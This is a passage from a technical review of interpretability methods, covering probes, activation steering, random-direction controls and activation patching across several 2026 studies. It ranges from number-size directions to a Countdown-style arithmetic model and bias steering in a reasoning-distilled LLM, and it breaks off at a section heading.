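Cacioli found a direction for number size by fitting a linear probe that predicts the logarithm of a number from its activation. Cacioli then added a multiple of this direction at one layer while the model answered 200 comparison questions. This is a form of steering because it uses no donor run, though Cacioli calls it activation patching.

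The planned experiment, which used numbers written as digits, failed because the models already answered 97.6% and 99.4% of the questions correctly, leaving little room for change. Cacioli then ran an exploratory version with expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", on which Llama's accuracy was 78.6%. The table shows the average size of the change in the probability of an answer, and its ratio to the change from ten random directions.

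| Model and layer | Change in probability | Ratio to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 (RSA peak) | 0.011 | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 (RSA peak) | 0.001 | 2.29 |

At layer 5 in Llama, pushing along the number-size direction shifted the probability by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for random directions, and stronger pushes had larger effects. At layer 23, the same direction had barely more effect than random directions, and the effect did not grow with stronger pushes.

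The value for layer 23 is uncertain because Cacioli's paper gives two figures. The results table gives 0.001, but the discussion gives 0.011, against 0.009 for random directions, which matches the ratio of 1.22. If 0.011 is correct, the late push has about 40% of the early push's effect, so the main difference between the layers is that random directions work almost as well at layer 23. If 0.001 is correct, the late push has almost no effect.

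The Mistral results also complicate the contrast. The effect at layer 22 was about a tenth of the effect at layer 13, but the ratio to random directions barely changed. The effect of random pushes must therefore have shrunk almost as much, which suggests that layer 22 was less sensitive to pushes in general or that the pushes there were smaller. Two layers per model are too few for a profile, and layer 13 of 32 is hardly early.

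The direction also came from numbers written as digits, whereas the successful test used numbers written in words. A model may represent "36" and "three dozen" similarly at one layer and differently at another. The effect at layer 23 may therefore be weak only because the direction for digits does not fit words there. Cacioli had planned to measure the arrangement of numbers written in words but did not do so.

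### The boundary between one and two digits

The boundary study used digits in both the profile and the comparisons. Cacioli compared two theories of how the numbers from 4 to 20 are spaced. The first uses logarithmic distance alone, and the second adds 1 to the distance between any number below 10 and any number that is 10 or higher. With natural logarithms, 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart under the first theory and 1.11 apart under the second, while 10 and 11 are 0.10 apart under both.

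The second theory fitted better at every layer in the later part of all six models. In Llama the gain was small, with the highest correlation rising from 0.921 to 0.940. The gain was much larger at the boundary between two and three digits, where the correlation rose from 0.442 to 0.676. An imaginary boundary at 15 made the fit worse, so adding a step to the theory is not enough to explain the improvement. Llama encodes both "9" and "10" as single tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain the result in this model.

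Cacioli ran the intervention only on Llama, fitting a probe that tells the two groups of numbers apart and pushing activations along its direction. Llama answered nearly every comparison correctly, so the study measured its confidence rather than accuracy, as the logit of the chosen answer minus the logit of the other. Confidence averaged 8.39 for pairs on opposite sides of a boundary and 7.77 for pairs on the same side with similar logarithmic distances. This difference of 0.62 is a useful reference for judging how much the pushes change confidence.

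| Layer | Size of the change in confidence | Random directions | Ratio | Change as a share of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70.1 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 43.6 | 39% |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 10.8 | 3% |
| 23 (near the RSA peak) | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34.3 | 9% |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12.1 | 2% |

The effect fell by a factor of about 34 between layers 5 and 16. Cacioli gives a factor of about 60, but that matches the fall from layer 5 to layer 27.

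The push raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8. Cacioli infers that the direction plays opposite roles at the two depths. The probe was fitted separately at each layer, so the directions themselves may also differ. Either way, testing only one layer could be misleading. If the effect changes gradually from +0.621 to −0.242, it passes through zero around layer 6 or 7. A researcher who tested only that layer would find no effect, even though the push has strong effects at layers 5 and 8.

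### Much stronger than random, but still negligible

At layers 16, 23 and 27, the boundary direction had 10 to 34 times the effect of a random direction but changed confidence by less than 0.06. A confidence of 8 means odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the model's answer. At layer 16, the boundary direction moves these odds to about 3,050 to 1, which makes no practical difference.

The ratio is high because random directions are a weak comparison. With a linear readout, the effect of a push is proportional to the cosine between its direction and the readout direction. In d dimensions, a random direction's absolute cosine with the readout direction averages about √(2/(πd)), or 0.0125 for d = 4,096. A direction that matched the readout perfectly would have a ratio of about 80, so a ratio of 10.8 needs a cosine of only about 0.13.

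This specificity ratio also depends on the model's width, d. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compared ablating concept directions with ablating ten random directions for each of 472 pairs of concept and model, and found a median ratio of 2,552. It measured how much of the separation between two classes of input each ablation removed. A random direction typically removes about 1/d of that separation, so the ratio is approximately d times the share that the concept direction removes. A concept direction that removes half of the separation scores about 1,000 in a model with 2,048 dimensions and 2,000 in one with 4,096. Henry confirmed that doubling a model's width doubles the ratio "for arithmetic reasons alone".

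The ratio is also imprecise because it uses only ten random directions. If the readout is linear, their average effect has a standard error of about 24%. Llama's ratio of 1.22 for number size at layer 23 is therefore compatible with no difference from random directions. The ratios of 10.8 and 34.3 in the boundary study are too large for this error to explain, so the late boundary direction does have an effect, though a small one.

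The ratio still helps separate two causes of a weak effect. Between layers 5 and 23, the effect of the boundary direction fell by a factor of 10.7. The effect of random directions fell by a factor of about 5.2, so the ratio only halved, from 70.1 to 34.3. If random directions are a fair guide to how strongly each layer responds to these pushes in general, a weaker response overall accounts for about 70% of the fall on a log scale (ln 5.2 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.70). A stronger push at layer 23 could make up for that part.

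### Did every layer receive the same push?

The general decline may be partly due to how the boundary study set the strength of the push. A full-strength push is as long as the probe's weight vector, and this length, |w|, differs between layers. Suppose the probe outputs 0 for numbers below 10 and 1 for the others, and the two groups are a distance g apart along its direction. Then |w| × g = 1, so the push has length 1/g, which is 1/g² as a fraction of the natural gap.

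If the gap is 1 at an early layer, the push covers all of it, but if the gap is 5 at a later layer, the push is 0.2 long and covers 4% of it. The effect could then fall by a factor of 25 even if the model relied on the direction equally at both layers. A clearer separation in the later layers would make the push weaker there, which is the pattern the study found.

Random pushes of the same length shrink too, so the specificity ratio partly corrects for this problem. A single-direction patch would avoid most of it because it moves each activation by the actual difference between donor and recipient at that layer.

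### A probe with more dimensions than data

The directions are also uncertain. Cacioli fitted the number-size probe to 26 averages in 4,096 dimensions and obtained a perfect fit at every layer. Such a probe would normally fit shuffled numbers perfectly too, so the fit cannot show which layer represents number size best. The 26 averages span at most 25 dimensions around their mean. In the remaining 4,071, the probe's weights can take any value without changing the fit. Ridge regression, the method used here, sets those weights to zero only because it penalizes large ones.

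As a check, Cacioli required the main axis of variation among the 26 averages to correlate with the logarithm of the numbers at more than 0.80. This shows that number size dominates the arrangement, but the probe's direction could still be far from this axis, because a probe that fits every point exactly can give large weights to axes with little variation. Fitting the probe to some of the numbers and testing it on the rest would be more informative, as would repeating the push along the main axis.

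### Is the late arrangement unused?

Cacioli suggests that early layers hold the sizes of numbers in a form that the model uses for comparisons, while late layers hold a summary that may help it predict other text. This is plausible, because the model may already have compared the numbers by layer 23 and passed the result to the position where it writes the answer. The representations at the numbers' own positions could then remain clearly arranged by size but no longer affect the comparison.

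Cacioli also names the main alternative, that late layers use number size through several directions or a nonlinear readout. The intervention tests only whether a push along one direction is sufficient to change the answer, not whether the model needs the information. A push could also fail because it moves the activations of both numbers, such as 47 and 83, by the same amount. If the model compares them by subtraction, the difference stays the same.

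The two studies support these readings to different degrees. For number size in Llama, the late direction did no better than random ones, which fits the idea that the comparison does not use it. For the digit boundary, the late direction had 34 times the effect of random directions near the RSA peak, so it does affect later layers. The two results agree only in that the late effects are small, though Cacioli describes the second as an exact replication of the first.

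Patching the whole activation at the position of one of the numbers could help explain the mismatch. If replacing the entire activation of 47 with that of 91 at layer 23 left the comparison unchanged, the model would no longer be using the information at that position. If the comparison changed, the model would still be using information there that the probe's direction did not capture.

### How long a patched direction lasts

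A push at layer 5 can influence many more layers than a push at layer 23, but only if its effect persists. Sanghavi tested this with single-direction patches along the distance direction of the 12-layer image classifier, using 20 pairs of images with very different distances from the camera, and measured how far the distance estimates of probes at later layers moved towards those for the other image.

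| Patched layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| 11 | 48% | – | – | 48% |

How accurately probes estimate distance at a layer does not alone explain how long the effect of a patch at that layer lasts. Probes estimated distance equally well at layers 5 and 8. The effect at the patched layer is 100% by construction, and one layer later 54% of it remained after a patch at layer 5 and 76% after a patch at layer 8.

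Sanghavi attributes this decay to recomputation at each layer, but that may not explain all of it, because the probes at different layers also measure different directions. Suppose a patch changes the activation along one probe's direction and the change remains intact in the residual stream. If the next layer's probe measures a direction 60 degrees from the first, it detects only half of the change, provided both probes have weight vectors of similar length. The angles between the probes would show how much of the decay comes from this rotation.

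As in Sanghavi's ablation experiment, these figures measure a probe's output, not how the classifier labels the image. A change that the distance probe no longer detects may still affect the model's output, because later layers may already have converted it into another form. The push at layer 5 in Llama could work this way, strongly affecting the comparison even if little of it remains along the original direction.

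### Damage that depends on the layer, and a repair that does not depend on the direction

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, show why random-direction controls are needed even after an apparently successful repair. They studied Chameleon-7B, a model that represents both text and pieces of images as tokens. They used the mean difference between the starting vectors of text tokens and image tokens as a vision–language axis, then ablated this axis while the model answered questions in text only.

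A navigation task asked whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point, and another task asked for the value of logical expressions. A probe using the whole activation told the two tasks apart perfectly at all 32 layers, largely because they use different words. Ablation had a much more local effect, lowering accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 points at layer 5 and by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, but by no more than 6 points at layers 0 to 4.

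In a separate run, the researchers tried to repair the damage by adding a fixed amount of the axis at the next layer:

| Intervention | Accuracy on navigation |
|---|---|
| None | 47.2% |
| Ablation at layer 5 | 34.0% |
| Ablation at layer 5, addition at layer 6 | 42.0% |
| Ablation at layer 20 | 48.0% |
| Ablation at layer 20, addition at layer 21 | 45.6% |

Adding the axis at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 lost points. In a control, 22 random axes added at the same strength recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The chosen axis was less than a fifth of a standard deviation above that average. If the recoveries followed a normal distribution, about nine of the 22 random axes would do at least as well. The recovery at layer 6 is therefore not strong evidence that the axis carries the missing information.

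Zhang and colleagues describe the recovery as local to these layers but not specific to the axis. This is unsurprising, because ablation removes a component that varies from token to token, while the repair adds the same amount to every token and so cannot restore those differences. Doubling the amount reduced accuracy to zero.

The damage did depend on the direction. For a stricter comparison, the researchers ablated the axis at layers 0 to 7, then repeated the test with 20 random directions, scaling each removal to change every activation by the same length as removing the axis did. With the chosen axis, navigation accuracy fell by 15.2 points more than accuracy on logical expressions. With the random directions, the difference averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none produced as large a difference as the chosen axis.

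The damage also depended on the layer, since the same ablation at layer 20 caused none. Layer 20 may still matter for navigation, because the ablation there removed very little that differed between inputs. The researchers derived the axis from the model's starting vectors and used it unchanged at every layer. Activations varied along it 5.3 times as much as along a random direction at layer 5, but only 0.4 times as much at layer 20. Ablating a direction fitted at layer 20 might have had a larger effect.

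The accuracy figures also need caution. The navigation task has yes-or-no answers, so the unmodified model did no better than guessing. In the original scan, ablation at layer 5 reduced accuracy from 42.0% to 14.4%, far below chance. The model may often have failed to give a usable answer, which is different from losing the ability to track positions. The same ablation lowered accuracy by 27.6 points in one run and 13.2 in the other, a difference larger than the entire recovery.

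### Choosing a random control

Different random controls test different explanations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three kinds of random control with contrastive activation addition, which steers a model using the average difference in activations between paired examples. The table also includes the control that Zhang and colleagues used for ablation.

| Control | Alternative explanation that it tests |
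|---|---|
| Random direction with the same length of push | Any push of this size would work |
| Random ablation scaled to remove the same length | The chosen direction simply removes more of the activation |
| Random direction scaled to change the output probabilities equally | Any equally disruptive push would work |
| Direction from shuffled labels | The fitting procedure would produce such a direction from any labels |

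For the third control, the researchers scaled each random push until its effect on the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was within 10% of the target. The push can need to be very long, since a random direction has little effect at ordinary lengths. For the fourth, they swapped the positive and negative examples in each pair with probability one half, averaged the differences and rescaled the result.

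They tested 20 control directions of each of three kinds, but only after fixing the layer and strength. The order matters because trying many settings for a chosen direction, then testing random directions only at the best one, gives the chosen direction an unfair advantage. All three kinds had effects near zero, while the steering directions kept a clear effect.

The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If a chosen direction beats all n random ones, its rank gives a p-value of 1/(n + 1), the smallest possible. That is 9% for the ten directions in Cacioli's experiments, 4.8% for 20 and 1% for 100.

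## Directions that predict correct reasoning but do not improve it

The number directions in Cacioli's studies had little effect at the layers where the numbers were most clearly arranged. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for a property much closer to reasoning, whether a model is on its way to a correct answer. They trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle and found directions that predicted its success well. Steering along them changed some answers but did not reliably produce more correct ones.

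### An arithmetic puzzle with backtracking

The puzzle, ChainSearch, comes from the numbers round of the television game Countdown. The player receives six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and tries to reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Each number can be used at most once, and every result must be a positive integer.

In ChainSearch, the model also writes out its search. After each calculation, it lists the numbers it has left, and it can write BACK to restore an earlier list. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one training trace runs as follows:

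1. 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450.
2. BACK to the six original numbers.
3. 10 × 50 = 500, which leaves 3, 6, 10, 75 and 500.
4. 500 − 75 = 425, which is the target.
5. SUCCESS, followed by the final expression, (10 × 50) − 75.

Only the final expression counts as the answer.

The model is a transformer with four layers and 3 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. Nwadike and colleagues trained it from scratch in two stages. It first learned legal moves from 6.9 million random searches, then trained on about 808,000 solutions produced by a version of A*, a standard algorithm that continues from the most promising state found so far. After the second stage, it answered 71% of test problems correctly. The small size matters because the model must generate new answers for every steering test, so searching hundreds of settings would take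 a great deal of computation in a large model.

### Two labels and three kinds of direction

The researchers used two labels for correctness. Reachability is whether the model can still reach the target from its current numbers without backtracking. Final-answer correctness is whether the whole trace ends in a correct expression. The labels can differ because a model can back out of a dead end and succeed, or make a mistake while the target is still reachable.

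If the target is 425 and only 3 and 450 remain, the state is a dead end, because the two numbers can only make 453, 447, 1,350 and 150. The paper gives the state after the first step of the trace above as an example of a dead end, but 425 is still reachable: 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. If many reachability labels contain the same error, the directions based on them will be less accurate. Final-answer labels don't have this problem, because anyone can check an expression with a short calculation.

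Nwadike and colleagues then looked for directions in three ways:

- **Probe:** they used the weights of a linear probe for the label.
- **Mean difference:** they took the mean-difference direction between positive and negative examples.
- **Direct optimisation:** they froze the model and adjusted a vector so that adding it to the activations made a correct final expression more probable.

They used direct optimisation only for final-answer correctness. The model never outputs a judgment of reachability, so there was nothing equally direct to optimise.

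The search covered the main decision points in a trace, including both numbers in a calculation, the operator, the result, the new list, BACK and SUCCESS. At each point, the researchers examined 41 places in the model: every attention head, residual stream and MLP output, plus the final activation. They could optimise directly at only 30 of them, because a change in the last layer cannot reach later tokens through attention.

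### How well the activations predict success

From early in the trace, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct. After a small initial dip, their AUROC on held-out traces rose steadily to about 0.94, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 2.2 if the projections are normally distributed. The pattern was similar across the model's components and remained when the researchers excluded traces with more than eight BACK steps.

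The early and late parts of this curve may have different explanations. Early on, a probe could predict success from the difficulty of the problem alone. With the numbers 1, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 100, for instance, the paper's solution takes one step for a target of 101 but five steps for 103. Near the end, the model has already written most of its search, so the probe may only detect that the search has succeeded. To separate difficulty from progress, a researcher could generate several answers to the same problem and test whether the probe distinguishes the correct ones from the wrong ones.

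Nwadike and colleagues also compared the directions using cosine similarity. Directions from probes and mean differences changed little between neighbouring tokens at the attention heads. Across the whole trace, mean-difference directions were the most stable. This stability makes a common direction for correctness more plausible, but a direction that measures difficulty would also be stable, because difficulty stays the same throughout a trace.

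The two labels, reachability and final-answer correctness, produced related but different directions. At the attention heads, the cosine between their mean-difference directions was around 0.5. Under the cos² rule, a patch along one would have a quarter of the effect of a patch along the other.

The optimised vectors differed even more from the rest. In the residual stream and MLP outputs, they overlapped with the plane containing the probe and mean-difference directions about as little as a random vector would. The overlap was strong in only a few attention heads. The vectors that made correct expressions more probable therefore mostly pointed in different directions from those that predicted correct answers.

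### The steering search

The researchers started with the attention heads, where the directions were most stable. They varied the method, the label, the token position, the number of heads, the strength of the push and how often they applied it. They also compared a fixed total strength with a fixed strength per head, then extended the search to the residual stream and MLP outputs.

They chose settings on validation data and tested each one on 256 or 512 held-out problems, comparing every steered answer with an unsteered answer to the same problem. They planned to use all 16,114 test traces only if these first tests showed a promising effect. They tested 236 settings in 68,096 paired comparisons.

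None of the methods improved the answers consistently. The table shows three of the results for steering attention heads, each on 256 problems. The first two rows show the largest numbers of corrected answers in this experiment. The intervals are approximate and calculated from the counts.

| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
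|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 | +0.4 (−1.9 to +2.7) |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 | +0.8 (−1.4 to +2.9) |
| Probe, all 22 available heads | 3 | 7 | −1.6 (−4.0 to +0.9) |

At an accuracy of about 71%, roughly 74 of the 256 answers would be wrong without steering, and five corrections are about 7% of those. An exact sign test on the result for direct optimisation gives a p-value of 0.73, so a split of 5 to 3 is compatible with chance. The intervals rule out a large improvement in these settings but not a gain of one or two points. A few of the 236 settings should also look good by luck, so a single favourable result would need a second test on new problems.

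Choosing heads by how well they separated the classes was no better than choosing them at random, and reversing the direction did not reverse its effect. Steering with reachability directions did not consistently improve final answers. Steering before every calculation, or also after each new or restored list, changed more answers, but most of the additional changes were for the worse.

The pushes did change the length of traces, the use of BACK and how often the final expression was readable, although the changes followed no common pattern. These effects rule out the simplest explanation for a null result, that the intervention never reached the output.

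The choice of how strongly to push is a weaker part of the search. The researchers tested each strength on only 16 validation problems, of which the model would normally get about five wrong. A push that corrected 10% of wrong answers would fix only half an answer on average. The researchers could therefore use the validation data to identify harmful strengths, but not the best one.

Direct optimisation is also a limited test of whether a vector can improve reasoning. During training, the researchers kept the model's original trace fixed and adjusted the vector to make a correct expression more probable at the end. If the model's search had failed, they took that expression from an A* solution, which may have had little to do with what the model had written. To help in a new attempt, a vector would have to improve the search itself, which the training did not reward.

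Nwadike and colleagues conclude that linear decodability does not guarantee a useful steering direction, and they suggest looking for nonlinear representations of correctness. The conclusion follows from their results, but the case for nonlinear representations is less clear, because a model could represent correctness linearly without using it. The study also covers only one very small model, which performs only ChainSearch, and only interventions that add a fixed vector. Additive steering has affected larger reasoning models, and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that trained vectors transfer to other models in the same family.

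### Why a predictor of success may not produce it

A projection can predict success only because it reflects the state the model has reached. After the third step of the example, the target is reachable because the list contains both 500 and 75. The model's activations may reflect this, and a probe could then detect it. Increasing the same projection in another trace does not add 500 or 75 to the list, and later tokens can still attend to the actual numbers.

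The next step also differs between problems, with one state requiring subtracting 75 and another multiplying by 9. As with the yes-or-no problems in the calculated example, averaging removes most of the information about which move is right in each state. Even if the model responds to the push as it would to a promising position, the push does not specify which move to make.

A correctness signal could still help a model decide when to backtrack, but adding a constant to the signal is a poor way to improve that decision. Suppose the model writes BACK whenever its projection on the reachability direction is below 1. The projections have a standard deviation of 1 and average 2 in good states, from which the target is reachable, and 0 in dead ends. The model then misses 16% of dead ends and abandons 16% of good states. Adding 0.5 to every projection makes it miss 31% of dead ends and abandon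 7% of good states. If there are equal numbers of dead ends and good states, the overall error rate rises from 16% to 19%. Subtracting 0.5 raises it by the same amount.

The push moves every projection equally, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold and cannot improve the separation. If training has already put the threshold near the best value, a small push in either direction does little, and a larger one does harm. This would explain why neither sign of the direction worked reliably in ChainSearch, although the experiments do not show that the model uses such a threshold. A better test would push only the dead-end states towards "unreachable" and measure whether the model backtracks more often.

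Steering along a direction that contains the answer itself can work much better. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They computed the difference in mean activations, at the last token before the written reasoning, between questions the model later answered "yes" and those it answered "no". In five Gemma and Qwen models, this direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

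Cox and colleagues then steered the model at the layer with the highest AUROC while it wrote its reasoning. Pushing along the direction towards the opposite answer flipped correct answers more often than equally large pushes at right angles to it. In one example, the steered model justified its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The direction worked here because "yes" is the same output for every question. A direction for "correct" would have to move the model towards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others.

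### Declining to answer is easier to steer than answering correctly

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar contrast with factual questions from PopQA. They asked LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B each question six times and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each model, they calculated the mean difference between questions it never answered correctly and questions it answered correctly at least once. They steered towards the first group, which they labelled "unknown".

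The table shows the percentage-point increase in "I don't know" answers caused by steering. Errors count as uncertain if the model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of five further attempts, and as confident if it did so in at least four.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | +44 | +7 | +5 |
| Qwen | +30 | +9 | +4 |
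| Gemma | +18 | +1 | +2 |

Steering rarely recovered correct answers. Sadeghi and Becker looked at questions on which the model's main answer was wrong but one of its further attempts was right. Steering corrected about eight of 71 such questions in LLaMA (11%), one of 33 in Qwen (3%) and one of 35 in Gemma (3%). A random direction corrected about four, two and three, respectively. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the corrections as small pushes on answers that were nearly tied, rather than retrieval of the missing fact.

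A fixed vector can make "I don't know" more likely because that reply is the same for every question, whereas a correct answer depends on the question. The experiment shows that a vector can change the general form of a reply much more easily than it can supply the content. It does not directly test whether a model can be steered towards correct answers, because the push was towards "unknown".

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports similar failures in models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Steering along a correctness probe or a mean difference changed the outputs but did not change success in the intended direction. Each test used only six tasks, too few to detect a modest improvement.

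The same study also used reinforcement learning to train an adapter, a small network that changes the activations. Unlike direct optimisation in ChainSearch, this method bases the reward on whether a newly generated answer succeeds. On 12 held-out tasks with four attempts each, the success rate was 0.479 with the adapter, 0.458 with a random direction and 0.438 without steering. If each attempt counts as either a success or a failure, these rates correspond to 23, 22 and 21 successes out of 48.

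### The best probe is often a weak steering direction

Directions that predict correct reasoning can fail to improve it partly because of how they are chosen. Patching the direction that classifies inputs best may barely change the output, as in the calculated example with a low-variance axis.

Sadeghi and Becker measured this trade-off along a continuous range of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹m

where m is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. They scaled every direction to length one. With a small λ, w takes full account of the covariance and approaches a classifier. As λ grows, it approaches the mean-difference direction. They tested directions for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment in the same three models, scaling each push to disturb unrelated text equally.

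The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean-difference directions. If the scores are normally distributed, these values correspond to a d of about 2.5 to 2.9 for the probes and 0.4 to 1.7 for the mean differences. The ranking was different for steering. On truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

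For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. Much of that advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering. But the main result, that the best steering direction lies closer to the mean difference than the best probe does, held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

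These results explain less about ChainSearch, where mean-difference directions failed as well.

### A reasoning model that hardly responds

Liu and Sreedhar found that the same steering method can work in one model and fail in a closely related one. Their paper, *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but received further training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

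The test questions invite familiar errors of judgment, such as ignoring how common something is or thinking that two events together are more likely than one of them alone. Liu and Sreedhar measured the lure rate, the share of questions on which the model gives the tempting biased answer. They trained a probe on activations from before the model started its answer, then added the probe's direction throughout the answer. They tested this steering on the three types of question on which the models were most vulnerable.

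In Llama, the lure rate fell steadily from 69% to 31% as the multiplier on the push rose from −5 to +5. The range was 37.5 points before rounding, and every output remained coherent. In the reasoning model, pushing at each of four layers, including the one where the probe worked best, changed the lure rate only slightly and without a clear trend. The range at layer 31 was 5.0 points.

A model can avoid the tempting answer and still be wrong, so a lure rate is not quite an error rate. The difference in response is nonetheless large, but the reasoning model may still use the distinction. A direction from before the answer may fit the activations poorly once the model is reasoning, and Liu and Sreedhar found that separability changes during the written reasoning. The model may also correct the effect of an early push as it works through the problem.

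Cox and colleagues also found that pushing a reasoning model along the probe direction rarely flipped its answer. Pushing it along directions at right angles to the probe direction rarely did either, so the weak result may reflect a general resistance to pushes of that size rather than the model not using the probe direction.

### When a push is too small to test anything

Liu and Sreedhar also tried steering other parts of the reasoning model's output, again without an effect. In these follow-up tests, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities was close to zero while the model processed the prompt, so the tests provide almost no evidence about whether the direction matters. The near-zero divergence applies to the follow-ups and does not by itself explain the main experiment's result.

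A standard result called Pinsker's inequality shows how much a given divergence can do. If D is the KL divergence in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, the probability of any outcome can change by at most

√(D/2)

With a divergence of 0.0001 at one token, the probability of any set of next tokens can change by at most 0.7 percentage points. With a divergence of 0.02, it can change by up to 10 points. A push with a divergence of 0.0001 therefore cannot change the probability of a one-token answer by 10 points.

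Divergences at individual tokens add up over longer answers. Changing the share of biased answers by 37.5 points requires a total divergence of at least 2 × 0.375² ≈ 0.28 on average. A one-token answer needs all of that at its single token, while a 1,000-token answer needs an average of only 0.00028 per token. A measurement on the prompt alone can therefore miss small effects that accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. For a reasoning model, it is better to measure the divergence on the text the model writes.

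A multiplier alone is a poor measure of a push's strength, because activations vary in length between layers and models. Researchers can set the strength in several ways, each of which makes a different quantity comparable.

| Way of setting the strength | What is the same across interventions | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of a unit vector | Length of the push | Length of the activations |
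| Fraction of the activation's length | Relative length of the push | Natural variation along the direction |
| Fraction of the gap between class means | Size relative to the natural difference | Sensitivity of later layers |
| KL divergence on neutral text | General disturbance of the output | Disturbance on the task |

Sadeghi and Becker combined the second and fourth methods. They tried each direction at six strengths, set as fractions of the activation's length, and measured the KL divergence on 200 ordinary sentences. They compared all directions at the same divergence, which was the one the mean difference produced at a strength of 0.1 in LLaMA and Qwen, and 0.01 in Gemma, whose activations are much longer at the layer they studied. They caution that directions that disturb the model equally on neutral text may not do so on the task.

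A push that is too strong is also uninformative. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, answers became unreadable at high strengths, and pushes at right angles to the answer direction flipped up to about half of the remaining answers, the rate expected if the model chose at random between two options. A useful test needs strengths between these extremes, where the output changes measurably but the model can still do the task.

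The study of looped models included simple checks before steering. A push of zero strength left the output exactly unchanged, while stronger pushes had larger effects on the logits, lasting about 32 tokens. These checks make a null result more informative, but they do not show that the push could have changed the answer. A researcher can test this with a positive control, such as a yes-or-no direction known to flip answers, at the same layer and strength. If the positive control works and the correctness direction does not, the failure is more likely due to the direction than to the size of the push.

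## Patching one layer or one token position

Steering can fail because the researcher chose the wrong direction. A whole-state patch avoids this problem by copying the entire activation, but a weak result still doesn't show that the patched layer is unimportant. The patching code may contain an error, the model may read the same information at other token positions, or later layers may undo the change.

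### A null result and an impossible one

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) compared runs in which a model had to process either a correct or an incorrect answer to the same question. One of the 300 questions is whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, although the short distance suggests walking. Probes distinguished the two kinds of run best at intermediate layers, with a peak accuracy of 74% to 85% in six models.

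Marín then tested whether any single layer was responsible for the difference. The patch replaced the input to one layer in the incorrect run with the corresponding state from the correct run. Recovery here is the fraction of the gap in the correct answer's logit that the patch closed.

Average recovery differed across the three models. In LLaMA-2 13B, it was about 0 at every depth and for every type of question. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 on questions with a misleading cue, like the one about the car wash, and −0.06 on neutral questions. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1 at every layer, and 1.38 on one type of question.

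Marín discounts the Mistral result partly because its standard deviation was 0.96. But a standard deviation measures the spread across questions, not the uncertainty of the average. If the patch covered all 182 questions of this type, the standard error is about 0.07, so an average of 0.32 is clearly above zero. Marín also notes that the effect did not persist across neighbouring layers, which is a better reason for caution.

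Marín rejected the StableLM-2 result as an error, reasoning that the input to the first layer cannot contain the answer and that recovery cannot exceed 1. Because of how the software stores this model's layers, the patch copied states from the wrong depth, and even the first layer received states from a nearly finished computation.

Neither reason holds for every patching experiment. Makelov and colleagues patched the whole state in GPT-2 Small and found an effect above 100% without any such error. Whether a patch at the first layer can recover the answer depends on how the two runs differ. Marín describes runs that are identical except for the last token. Since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, all tokens before the last have the same activations in both runs. Copying the last token's state from the correct run into the incorrect one makes the two runs identical from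 that layer onwards, so recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer, including the first.

By this reasoning, an average of 1.38 and an average near 0 are both impossible. The sample answers in the paper's appendix suggest a possible explanation for the average near 0, because they are longer than one token (for example, "Drive. You need the car at the car wash."). If the experiment used such answers, the runs differed at several positions, and a patch at only one of them could fail in the early layers. A patch at the position that produces the measured output should still succeed in the last few layers, because little computation remains, but recovery in LLaMA-2 stayed near 0 there too. The null result therefore needs to be retested with a patch that passes basic checks.

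### Checking that a patch works

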